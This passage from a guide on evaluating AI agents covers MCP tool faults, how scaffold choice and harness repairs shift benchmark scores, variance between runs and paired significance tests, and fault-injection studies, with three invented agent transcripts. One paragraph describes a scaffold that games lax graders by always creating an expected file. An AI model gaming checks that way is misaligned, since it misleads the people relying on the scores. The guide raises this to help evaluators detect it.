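Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, examined 407 bug reports from public projects with MCP servers written in Python. They excluded 24 reports whose cause was unclear and sorted the rest by where the fault arose. Some reports described more than one fault, so they assigned 419 labels.

| Place of the fault | Share of labels | Example |
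|---|---|---|
| Server and its tools | 31.7% | A tool's schema does not match the arguments it accepts |
| Server and the application that starts it | 28.6% | The application looks for the server program in the wrong folder |
| The server's own set-up | 27.5% | A required package is missing |
| Documentation | 6.9% | A mistake in an example configuration |
| General programming | 5.3% | A typing error in the code |

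More than half of the faults concern the server's set-up or its connection to the application. Many of these stop the server from starting or connecting, so an evaluator can find them before running a model. One easily overlooked fault is printing the log to the wrong channel. A server on the same computer as the application often sends it messages through standard output, the channel to which programs normally print text. If the server also prints its log there, the application tries to read a log line as a protocol message, and the connection may fail.

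Bug reports leave out the faults that nobody notices. Only five reports describe tools that record a success without having the intended effect, and such faults are probably more common than that. Taraghi and colleagues also surveyed 41 people who work with MCP. Two-thirds had met problems with how tool results were handled, such as results that were too long or in the wrong format, although only 18 of the 419 labels were for such problems. The researchers had collected more than 10,000 email addresses for the survey, so the 41 who answered may have had more trouble than most.

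### Can MCPMark's failures be blamed on models?

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 127 tasks with five MCP servers, which give access to local files, PostgreSQL databases, a web browser (through Playwright), GitHub and Notion (a service for notes and documents). Each task starts from a prepared state. After the run, a script checks the state the agent left, and the harness then resets the environment.

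The tasks went through more checks than usual. An expert completed each task and altered the final state to see whether the script could tell right outcomes from wrong ones. The team also re-examined the tasks that no model had solved. These checks show the tasks are possible, but not necessarily through the MCP server, because the paper does not state whether the experts used its tools.

All the models are now old. The best of them, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, passed 52.6% of its runs. It solved 68.5% of the tasks at least once in four attempts and 33.9% in all four (its pass^4). Claude Sonnet 4 passed 28.2% of its runs, and its pass^4 was 12.6%.

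Von Csefalvay (2025), in *A slow walk out of Dikika Cave*, blames the failures entirely on the models and considers MCP's infrastructure good. The results support this only in part. GPT-5 solved 87 of the 127 tasks at least once, so the servers and graders for those tasks let a capable agent succeed. When another model fails one of those tasks, a permanently broken server is probably not the cause, though the server's interface may still suit GPT-5 better.

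GPT-5 never solved the other 40 tasks, which account for about two-thirds of its failed runs. Those tasks may be too hard, or something may always block them. GPT-5 solved 44 tasks in some attempts but not others. On these 44, the model may have made different choices, or a remote service may have been slow or limited the rate of requests.

Wu and colleagues observe that models generally do better with local services than with remote ones such as GitHub and Notion, and suggest that developers have less training data for remote services. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the two groups also differ in their tasks, servers and exposure to network problems. GPT-5 passed 76.2% of the database runs and 47.8% of the GitHub runs, but only 43.0% of the browser runs, even though the browser counts as a local service.

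One result may reflect an interface problem. Grok 4 had the second-highest overall score, 31.7%, but passed only 3 of 112 runs with Notion, while OpenAI's o3 passed 27 despite a lower overall score of 25.4%. Grok 4 may be bad at using Notion, or the server may be rejecting its calls, since the scaffold converts every server's tool definitions into OpenAI's format and some Notion tasks involve nested properties. The transcripts of a few failed Notion runs would show whether the server rejected the calls.

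Error logs from MCP tests mix model mistakes with harness and tool problems. *MCPToolBench++* (2025) lists empty arguments, which are probably the model's mistake, alongside a browser that was not installed and a session that the server could no longer find.

### An order for the checks

The checks below start with the cheapest. Microsoft has released its survey program, MCP Interviewer, which automates parts of the second and third.

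1. **List the definitions as the model receives them.** Take them from the request that the scaffold sends to the model, not from the server's reply to `tools/list`. *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (2026) deals with changes that agent software makes after the content has left the server. Look for missing tools, shared names, shortened descriptions and lost argument types. Save the list with every run, because a server can change its tools at any time.
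2. **Measure their length.** Count the tokens in each definition and in all of them together, and compare the number of tools with the model provider's limit. If a few definitions take up most of the space, check whether the tasks need those tools.
3. **Call each tool by hand.** Use arguments from a real task, and include a request that should return a lot of data. Record the length of the result and whether it contains the identifiers needed for the next call. For a tool that changes something, check the change as well as the message.
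4. **Provoke each error.** Leave out an argument, use the wrong type, ask for a record that does not exist and let the login expire. For rate limits and timeouts, use a simulated server so that you do not overload a real one. Check that the error flag is set, that the text reaches the model, and that the agent can follow any advice with the tools it has.
5. **Rerun the failed tasks with only the needed tools.** Take the list of tools from the reference solution, and rerun the same tasks with the full set for comparison.

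The invented messages below show what to look for in the fourth check:

| What the agent should do | Unhelpful message | Helpful message |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | "Error 429" | "Rate limit reached before the message went out. Call `send_message` again in 10 seconds." |
| Change the arguments | "Invalid request" | "`date` must be later than today, 7 March 2027." |
| Stop | "Access denied" | "This account cannot delete projects, and no available tool can change that." |

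If the agent succeeds more often with only the needed tools, the extra tools may have confused it or taken up too much of its context. But a short list also gives a hint, because an agent that has only `find_invoice` and `send_message` can guess most of the plan. To test for this, the evaluator can remove the tools that compete with a needed one, such as a second search tool, and keep the unrelated ones.

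An evaluator also cannot assume that fewer tools will help. *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) found that giving six models automatic access to MCP tools lowered their accuracy by 9.5% on average. But in *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, MCP tools raised the accuracy of most models. They sometimes helped even on tasks where no tool was useful, which the paper attributes to the model being able to rule out irrelevant approaches.

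## Changing one part at a time to find the cause

Inspecting the parts of a test shows which ones might be lowering the score. To find out whether one of them does, the evaluator has to change it and run the agent again. In a *controlled comparison*, the evaluator changes one part of the set-up, keeps the model, tasks, limits and other settings the same, and runs each version several times. If the scores of the two versions differ by more than the scores of identical runs do, the changed part is the likely cause.

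Keeping everything else the same takes some care. If an evaluator repairs a search tool on Monday and compares the new runs with Friday's, the results may differ because the model's host slowed down or a website changed over the weekend. Alternating the old and new versions on the same machines during the same hours is safer. The number of attempts must match too, because a version that retries each failed task will score higher even if it is otherwise no better.

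Two faults can also hide each other. Suppose a container lacks a package that the task needs, and the grader also rejects correct answers. Installing the package alone doesn't raise the score, because the grader still rejects the answer, and repairing the grader alone doesn't either, because the agent still can't produce a correct one. An evaluator who tried each repair separately would dismiss both. It is therefore better to make all the suspected repairs together and, if the score rises, undo them one at a time to see which ones mattered.

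### Two models and two scaffolds

An evaluator who tests one model in two scaffolds can learn that one of them lowers that model's score, but not whether it would lower other models' scores too. Testing two models in only one scaffold doesn't show whether the lower-scoring model is weaker or just poorly suited to that scaffold. If the evaluator tests both models in both scaffolds, they can see whether a scaffold lowers both models' scores or only one's, and whether the same model scores lower in both.

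Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several open models on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two scaffolds: their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features. The table shows averages over ten runs for two of the models.

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

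With nano-agent, Devstral-2 solves twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview, but an evaluator who used only R2E-Gym would conclude that the models are equally good. Devstral-2 scores almost 29 points lower with R2E-Gym than with nano-agent. DeepSWE-preview scores no lower, perhaps because its developers trained it in R2E-Gym.

The comparison does not show what goes wrong for Devstral-2. The researchers ran DeepSWE-preview on their own servers but reached Devstral-2 through its developer's service, so the fault could be in the messages between R2E-Gym and that service. Whatever the cause, Devstral-2 can still solve most of the affected tasks on some attempts. At a slightly different setting, it solved 35.4% of the tasks in R2E-Gym on a single attempt and about 60% at least once in five attempts. The next step would be to read the transcripts of tasks that it solves reliably in nano-agent but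 only sometimes in R2E-Gym.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues mainly studied randomness. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two settings, ten times each, for 60,000 runs in total. Within each set of ten identical repetitions, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a developer changes a prompt, runs the test once and scores 3 points higher, the increase may therefore be due to chance.

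The differences start early. In one example, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug in Django, a web framework. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task.

Both runs used a *temperature* of 0, at which the model should always pick its most likely next token. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences, and scores varied about as much as at normal settings. Temperature 0 can also change what the test measures. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%.

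Smaller effects take more runs to detect. If σ is the standard deviation between identical runs and δ is the difference to detect, an evaluator needs about 15.7 × (σ/δ)² runs of each version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (p < 0.05). At the study's median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 2 runs of each version, a 2-point improvement takes 9, and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

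These numbers apply to a test with 500 tasks. With 100 similar tasks, σ rises by a factor of √5 to about 3.4 points, and detecting a 5-point improvement takes eight runs of each version instead of two. Most evaluators would do better to look for large effects first, since a broken tool or a rejected message format often lowers the score by far more than 5 points.

### Comparing results task by task

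Comparing two versions on the same tasks also lets the evaluator look only at tasks whose results differ, because tasks that always pass or always fail give no information about the change.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once with the old edit tool and once with the new one. It passes 40 with the old tool and 49 with the new one. Twelve tasks turn from fail to pass, three turn from pass to fail, and the other 85 have the same result both times. If the tool made no difference, each of the 15 changed tasks would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like 15 tosses of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, is

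2 × (455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2^15 = 0.035,

where the four numbers in brackets count the ways to get 12, 13, 14 or 15 heads. This calculation is the exact form of *McNemar's test*. A result of p = 0.035 is fairly good evidence that the new tool helps. Treating the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of tasks gives p of about 0.20, which most people would dismiss as noise.

The same nine-point gain would be weaker evidence if 20 tasks had turned from fail to pass and 11 from pass to fail, because p would then be 0.15. Evaluators should therefore publish both counts as well as the two scores. They should also read the tasks that turned from pass to fail, since a repair may have broken something.

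Testing more changes raises the risk of a false positive. If an evaluator tries five changes that do nothing, the chance that at least one produces p < 0.05 is 23% (1 − 0.95^5). A simple protection is to rerun the change that seemed to work and count only the new runs.

### CORE-Bench: 42%, 78% and 95%

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after two changes, a new scaffold and repairs to the grading. Sayash Kapoor, who helped build both the test and the leaderboard that ran it, describes them separately in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025). His team had used its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, for every model. When the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead, the score rose to 78% with the original grading.

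Carlini had also noticed grading errors. The team checked the answers by hand and marked eight more tasks as correct. It removed another task because the paper's dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%. Readers can work out the number of tasks from the exact percentages on Princeton HAL's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

| Scaffold | Original grading | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
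| CORE-Agent | 42.2% (19 of 45) | Not given |
| Claude Code | 77.8% (35 of 45) | 95.5% (42 of 44) |

The scaffold therefore accounts for 36 of the 53 points, or 16 tasks, and the repairs for the other 17 points. The task counts are off by only one, or about two points. Adding eight tasks to 35 gives 43 of 44, or 97.7%, but Kapoor reports two remaining failures, which would be 42 of 44. The removed task may have been one of the 35 passes, or the original grader may already have accepted one of the eight answers.

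The empty cell in the table, CORE-Agent's score after the grading repairs, matters more because some of the grading faults may also have rejected correct answers from CORE-Agent. If they rejected four, its repaired score would be 23 of 44, or 52%. The repairs would then have added 10 points to CORE-Agent's score, and the gap between the scaffolds would be 43 points instead of 36. The split into 36 points for the scaffold and 17 for the repairs is correct only for the order in which the changes happened.

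Other Claude models show that the new scaffold did not help all of them equally:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +16 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +8 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +6 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −4 |

Opus 4.1 appears to be the best of these models with CORE-Agent and the worst with Claude Code, but each figure comes from a single run on 45 tasks. Opus 4.1 solved only four more tasks with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code, which could be chance, since p is at least 0.125 even if no task changed in the other direction. The gain for Opus 4.5 is too large to put down to chance, since p would be 0.011 even in the least favourable case, with 26 tasks won and 10 lost.

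The runs in the table may differ in more than their scaffold. The leaderboard labels the CORE-Agent results for both Sonnet models as runs with high reasoning effort, but it doesn't label the Claude Code results this way. For Opus 4.1, the 51.1% comes from a run without that label. None of the model's high-effort runs scored above 42.2%, which is also its score with Claude Code.

Kapoor is unsure why the scaffold made such a difference for Opus 4.5. He suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, get in the way of stronger ones. More spending doesn't explain the gain, since the Claude Code run cost $87 and the CORE-Agent run cost $169, according to the leaderboard.

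Claude Code differs from CORE-Agent in its prompts, its tools and much else, so swapping the whole scaffold can't show which part changed the score. An evaluator could test Kapoor's suggestion that detailed instructions lower Opus 4.5's score by deleting them from CORE-Agent and changing nothing else. If Opus 4.5 then scored close to 78%, the instructions were the problem. To test Kapoor's other suggestion, special tuning, the evaluator could run an equally strong model from another developer in both scaffolds. If that model gained as much from Claude Code as Opus 4.5 did, special tuning would be an unlikely explanation.

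### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

People can agree on what a scaffold change did and still disagree about which score is right. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

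In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises conversations that grow too long (*compaction*).

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
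| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. At the same level, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort. ARC Prize's policy is to use one run per result, which may be why Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort in the Standard harness. But random variation of the size seen on SWE-bench is too small to explain the gap between the harnesses.

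ARC Prize considers both results valid measures of different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to remember. ARC Prize believes a future AI with general intelligence should be able to succeed with this harness. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize's testing policy now allows for both kinds of result, labeled separately.

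ARC Prize also has a reason to distrust specially built scaffolds. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a hand-crafted scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The scaffold included some of its developers' own understanding of the first game.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) examines why the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the benchmark's semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI enabled retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose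 from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one-sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI argues that its models learned to use these features in training and have them in its products, so a test without them does not reflect real use. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, adds that the two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. But the page also lists Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own coverage had repeated the comparison without mentioning this. In the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

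Context management seems to me a different kind of help from a hand-crafted game strategy, because it contains no knowledge of any game.

People who played the games in ARC Prize's tests had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. In the Standard harness, the model can keep notes but loses its earlier reasoning. The 99.9% score is strong evidence that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, and the missing 37 points in the Standard harness are mostly due to an interface mismatch. The Standard score is more useful for comparing developers under identical conditions or seeing how well a model keeps its own notes.

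Retained reasoning and compaction changed together, and neither organisation has published separate scores for them, so the results do not show how much each contributed. Measuring this would take two more sets of runs, one with only retained reasoning and one with only compaction. MiniMax's M2 lost between 2 and 23 points when a scaffold dropped its reasoning, which suggests that retained reasoning can matter a lot by itself.

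### How much a better scaffold can add

In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's score can rise when only the scaffold changes. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout and started it with a bare scaffold that had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for submitting an answer. Nine other language models each had up to 20 rounds to read failed runs on 160 practice tasks and rewrite the scaffold's code. The researchers then froze the final version and scored it on 448 other tasks.

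| Scaffold | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Rewritten by Gemma-4-31B (smallest gain) | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol (largest gain) | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Built by people, one for each field | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The gains range from 6.2 to 16.6 points. Testing DeepSeek-V4-Flash only in the bare scaffold would have badly underestimated it, particularly on search. Search accounts for about 13 of the 16.6 points gained with GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold, because GPT-5.6 Sol added tools for searching the web and reading pages. On office work, where no such obvious tool was missing, no rewritten scaffold gained more than 3.3 points.

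Evaluators should expect smaller gains on ordinary tasks, because Huang and colleagues tried 2,329 candidate tasks in 12 scaffolds and kept those on which better scaffolds most consistently scored higher. Four models had written those 12 scaffolds. Three of them also took part in the final test and came first, second and third. They may be the best at building scaffolds, but the choice of tasks could have favoured their way of building them.

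The researchers also ran each experiment only once. They call it a milestone that some rewritten scaffolds beat the human-built one on general tasks, but the gap between 59.4% and 56.3% is two tasks out of 64.

The improvement also occurred with models other than DeepSeek's. When GLM-5.2 rewrote the scaffold for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the overall score rose from 13.9 to 29.2. But an overall gain can hide a loss on some tasks. With the scaffold Qwen3.7-Max wrote for it, GLM-5.2's overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, while its score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

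### Tuning a scaffold on the test

An evaluator who keeps changing a scaffold and watching the score will eventually find a version that does better on those tasks, whether or not it is a better scaffold. Suppose someone tries ten equally good versions, running each once on 100 tasks. If the standard deviation between runs is 3.4 points, the highest-scoring version will, on average, land about 5 points above their true level by luck. The evaluator can also add advice that fits only the test, such as a prompt line about a file that appears in three of the tasks.

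*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier studies of automatic scaffold improvement had tuned and scored their scaffolds on the same tasks. In the paper's own test, which tuned scaffolds on some Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks and scored them on others, the advantage of the improved scaffolds did not carry over to the new tasks.

They also checked whether the extra attempts used in tuning could explain the gains. When the agents could see the test results, an automatically improved scaffold raised the average score from 67.6% to 69.7%. The original scaffold scored 82.0% when the agents made five attempts at each task and a passing one was chosen. If a study compares a tuned scaffold with a single attempt in the old one, gains that seem to come from the scaffold may therefore come from the extra attempts.

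Evo-Bench did find gains on unseen tasks, probably because its starting scaffold lacked basic tools, whereas Wang and colleagues' starting scaffold already solved about two-thirds of the tasks. Wang and colleagues found larger gains on long games, including ARC-AGI-3, but their method adapted the scaffold to each game, so those gains do not show that one improved scaffold works everywhere.

The remedy is to set some tasks aside before reading any transcripts, make all changes using the others, and run the *held-out* tasks only after the scaffold is final. *HarnessCompass* (2026) used 50 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for tuning and kept 450 for scoring. The held-out set has to be large enough to show an effect. *DarwinX* (2026) tuned a scaffold on 94 tasks and held out 41, of which each of two models then solved three more than before. For either model alone, that gain can't be distinguished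 from chance, because p is at least 0.25 even if no task got worse.

Held-out tasks from the same test do not catch every shortcut. *Bad Genius* (2026) warns that a scaffold can exploit something all the tasks share. If every grader checks only that a file called `report.csv` exists, a scaffold that always creates this file will do well on the held-out tasks too. *Bad Genius* therefore recommends also changing the test's protocol, which in this example could mean asking for a different file name and checking the contents. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) instead scores its scaffold on five tests that it did not use in the first stage of tuning.

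Held-out tasks are necessary when the score is the reason for keeping a change, as with a reworded prompt or a different limit on search results. They aren't needed for every repair. If a tool is described as canceling meetings but leaves them in the calendar, the repair is right whatever it does to the score. An evaluator comparing models should give each the same amount of tuning, since a scaffold adjusted over weeks to one model's failures gives that model an advantage even on held-out tasks.

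## Deciding what is the model's own limit and correcting the score

Even a thorough search leaves some failed runs with no known fault in the harness or tools. Attributing one of these failures to the model requires separate evidence, because the search may have missed a fault. For example, the program that Bellibatlu and colleagues used to test tools against their descriptions missed 33 of 51 planted defects.

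### Three verdicts

An evaluator can give each audited failure one of three verdicts: harness fault, genuine model limit or unresolved. A *genuine model limit* has to meet five conditions:

1. The grader accepts correct solutions, and a person who regraded the run agrees that it failed.
2. The agent had enough time, memory and tokens.
3. The tools did what they reported, and the messages between model and tools arrived intact.
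4. The model fails with at least two interfaces that suit it.
5. A person, another model or a scripted agent has solved the task with the tools the agent had.

Calling a failure a *harness fault* requires a specific defect and evidence that the defect changed the result. The best evidence is that the model passes once the defect is fixed. Any failure that meets neither standard is *unresolved*.

Checking the fourth condition takes several attempts with each interface. If a model fails five times with each of two interfaces, its chance of success is probably below 26% (0.74^10 = 0.05), assuming the chance is the same with both, so it might still manage the task now and then. If it passes some attempts, those passes meet the fifth condition, and its other failures are a sign of unreliability, unless the transcripts show an intermittent fault, such as an overloaded host.

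If the failure disappears with the second interface, the cause is an interface mismatch. The failure belongs with the harness faults unless the test is meant to measure how the agent copes with the original tools.

### Three invented transcripts

All three transcripts below are invented. In the first, an agent has to change an order:

```text
Task: raise the number of chairs in order 118 from 10 to 12.

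set_quantity(order=118, item="chair", quantity=12)  ->  "Order updated."
get_order(order=118)                                ->  {"chair": 10}
set_quantity(order=118, item="chair", quantity=12)  ->  "Order updated."
get_order(order=118)                                ->  {"chair": 10}

Final answer: "The system confirms the change but still shows 10 chairs."
Grade: fail
```

The evaluator calls `set_quantity` by hand and finds that it never writes to the database. After the repair, the model passes all five runs. The evaluator attributes the original failure to the harness, even though the grader was right that the order still contained 10 chairs.

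```text
Task: book the room in Oslo with the lowest total price for three nights.

search_rooms(city="Oslo", nights=3)  ->  A: 130 per night, cleaning fee 90 per stay

B: 145 per night, no cleaning fee
book(room="A")                       ->  "Room A booked."

Grade: fail (expected room B)
```

Room A costs 480 including fees and room B costs 435, so the grader is right. The run was short and hit no limit, and the booking tool booked the room the agent asked for. The evaluator then presents the same prices as separate fields instead of text. The model books room A in all five attempts with each version, while another model books room B with the original tools. The failure is therefore the model's own, but it shows only that the model overlooks fees when it compares prices, not that it is bad at booking rooms in general.

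```text
Task: write the number of failed logins in auth.log to count.txt.

run("python count_logins.py")  ->  no result recorded
Run ended after 600 seconds.

Grade: fail (count.txt does not exist)
```

The agent may have written a program that never ends, or the machine may have stalled. The harness didn't save the program or record the machine's load, so the cause of the failure is unresolved. Repeating the task could show whether the model usually passes, but not what went wrong in this run.

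### Should an agent cope with bad tools?

In the first transcript, the agent noticed that the tool had not worked and said so. A more resourceful agent might have cancelled the order and placed a new one for 12 chairs. People disagree about whether a test should reward that workaround.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests cover only "happy paths", where every tool works and returns true information. Real services can time out or return outdated values. On this view, agents need to cope with bad tools to do real work, and a test without tool faults won't reveal which agents can't.

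Zhu, Sun and colleagues, by contrast, want every model tested in one fixed scaffold. They accept that an agent at work has to handle a changing environment, but they want the evaluator to control that environment during a test. They compare an agent test to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers measure the effect of a wing's shape without reproducing real flight. If a test of statistical knowledge has a search tool that fails at random, its score also measures persistence, and readers can't tell how much.

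They also compare a test to a written exam and add that a candidate who fails it is unlikely to succeed in practice. This is true only if the exam is sound, because an agent that failed when the grader removed a minus sign from its answer may still do well in practice.

The two sides partly agree, since Zhu, Sun and colleagues also list recovery from failures along the way among the abilities that only an agent test can reveal. But accidental faults are a poor test of recovery. They may hit one model more often than another, the log may not show when they occurred, and some make recovery impossible, such as a grader that rejects correct answers. A better test would break the tools deliberately and record each fault.

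### Experiments with broken tools

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing failures in a system to see whether it copes. Netflix's version, known as chaos engineering, does this to a running service. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the idea to agents. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) separately alters the tool's definition, the user's request and the tool's output to find the earliest stage at which a call goes wrong.

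*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, October 2026) is the most informative study for an evaluator. The study gave six models 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and put at most one fault into each run. Three types of fault were loud, meaning that the agent received an error message. The quiet fault returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing. The analysis excludes runs in which the fault did not take effect, which leaves 1,694 of 1,920 runs, including those given no fault.

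| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout (loud) | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool (loud) | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed argument (loud) | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value (quiet) | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the loud faults and 58.8% of the quiet ones. The baseline for both figures is in the first row, where agents reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which the call had worked.

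The last column also needs careful reading, because two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Only the missing tool clearly lowered that rate. An evaluator who expected every run to match a single clean run would have blamed timeouts for the 40% of timeout runs that did not, although fault-free runs differed from each other 36.7% of the time.

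The quiet fault seems harmless in the last column because it changed only what the agent read. If a tool reports a bank balance of 700 instead of 500, the account is still correct at the end of the run, but the agent may tell the customer the wrong balance, which a grader that checks only the account would miss.

It is unclear how well the missing-tool result measures recovery. Kraishan writes that calls after the fault behave normally, but also explains the result by saying that no retry can restore a lost tool. The agents gave up too soon if the tool came back, but some of them may have had no way to finish if it didn't.

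Models that reason at length before acting did not recover more often than their ordinary counterparts. They noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. A language model judged from the agents' text whether they had noticed a fault, so an agent that noticed one but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. The judge agreed with a person in 86% of the cases both labelled. The tested models were small or are now old, so these rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

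Zhu, Ma and colleagues tested stronger models on 400 tasks with simulated tools. They chose in advance where each fault would occur and gave every model the same faulty response. The table shows the success rates of two models, with and without a prompt that warned of tool failures and suggested how to recover.

| Model | No fault | Error, once | Error, permanent | Wrong value, once | Wrong value, permanent |
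|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered almost completely from one-off errors. Its drop to 49% without the warning therefore reflects how often it failed to recover unprompted, not a lack of ability. Wrong values remained much harder for both models even with the warning.

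Kraishan also prompted two Claude models to check each result, but this made no difference. The warning from Zhu, Ma and colleagues went further by telling the agent that tools might fail and what to do about it. A report on such a test should state which prompt the agents received, because the prompt can change the result by more than 20 points.

*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested random rejections instead. Its agents fill gaps in a plan, such as a course timetable with limits on price and credits. In one experiment, the software rejected 0%, 10% or 30% of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's tool calls. Scores fell noticeably at 10% and further at 30%, most of all on tasks with many gaps and misleading options. The results cover one model and one of the benchmark's six subject areas, and they appear only as a colour chart, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect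 than for its size.

A shortage of steps probably does not explain this drop. The model normally needed about 156 steps per task. If it had repeated every rejected call, it would have needed about 173 steps with 10% of calls rejected and 223 with 30%, and the limit was 600. However, the test also limits how often an agent may query each gap. Anyone who repeats the experiment should check that rejected calls do not count toward that limit, or the agent will lose information it cannot recover by retrying.

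Faults can also be so severe that they no longer test recovery. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) modelled its faults on bug reports from public MCP projects, and about 91% of them were permanent. Over 25 tasks, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Many of these runs probably gave the agent no good way to recover, so the drop is a poor measure of the agents' skill. The researchers call the mix of faults a stress test because people mostly report bugs that persist.

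The same study found that gpt-oss-120B did not keep a larger share of its score than the smaller gpt-oss-20B, although the uncertainty is wide enough to hide a modest difference. It also found runs that did well by avoiding the tools. One agent worked out unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. Agents that make fewer tool calls encounter fewer faults, so evaluators should report how many runs encountered a fault.

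### Reporting a clean and a faulty condition

An evaluator can satisfy both sides of the dispute by running the same tasks once with working tools and once with deliberate faults, and reporting both scores. The first score measures how well the model does the tasks, and the difference between the two measures how much the faults reduce its performance.

A single score would hide differences that matter to users choosing a model. In the tests by Zhu, Ma and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 69.8% when the tools worked. When a tool returned one temporary error, Claude scored 49.0% and DeepSeek scored 68.0%. On these figures, a company with reliable internal tools might prefer Claude, while one that depends on unreliable outside services might prefer DeepSeek.

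The comparison is fair only if every model faces the same faults and can recover from them. If a task has become impossible, the grader should accept a sensible decision to stop, as Zhu, Ma and colleagues' grader does. The software that causes the faults also needs to be checked. Iannillo and colleagues ran their agents with this software in place but set to change nothing, and found no detectable effect on the scores.

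### Correcting the score

Once the evaluator has judged a sample of runs, they can estimate what the score would have been without harness faults:

corrected score = *s* + (1 − *s*)*qc* − *se*

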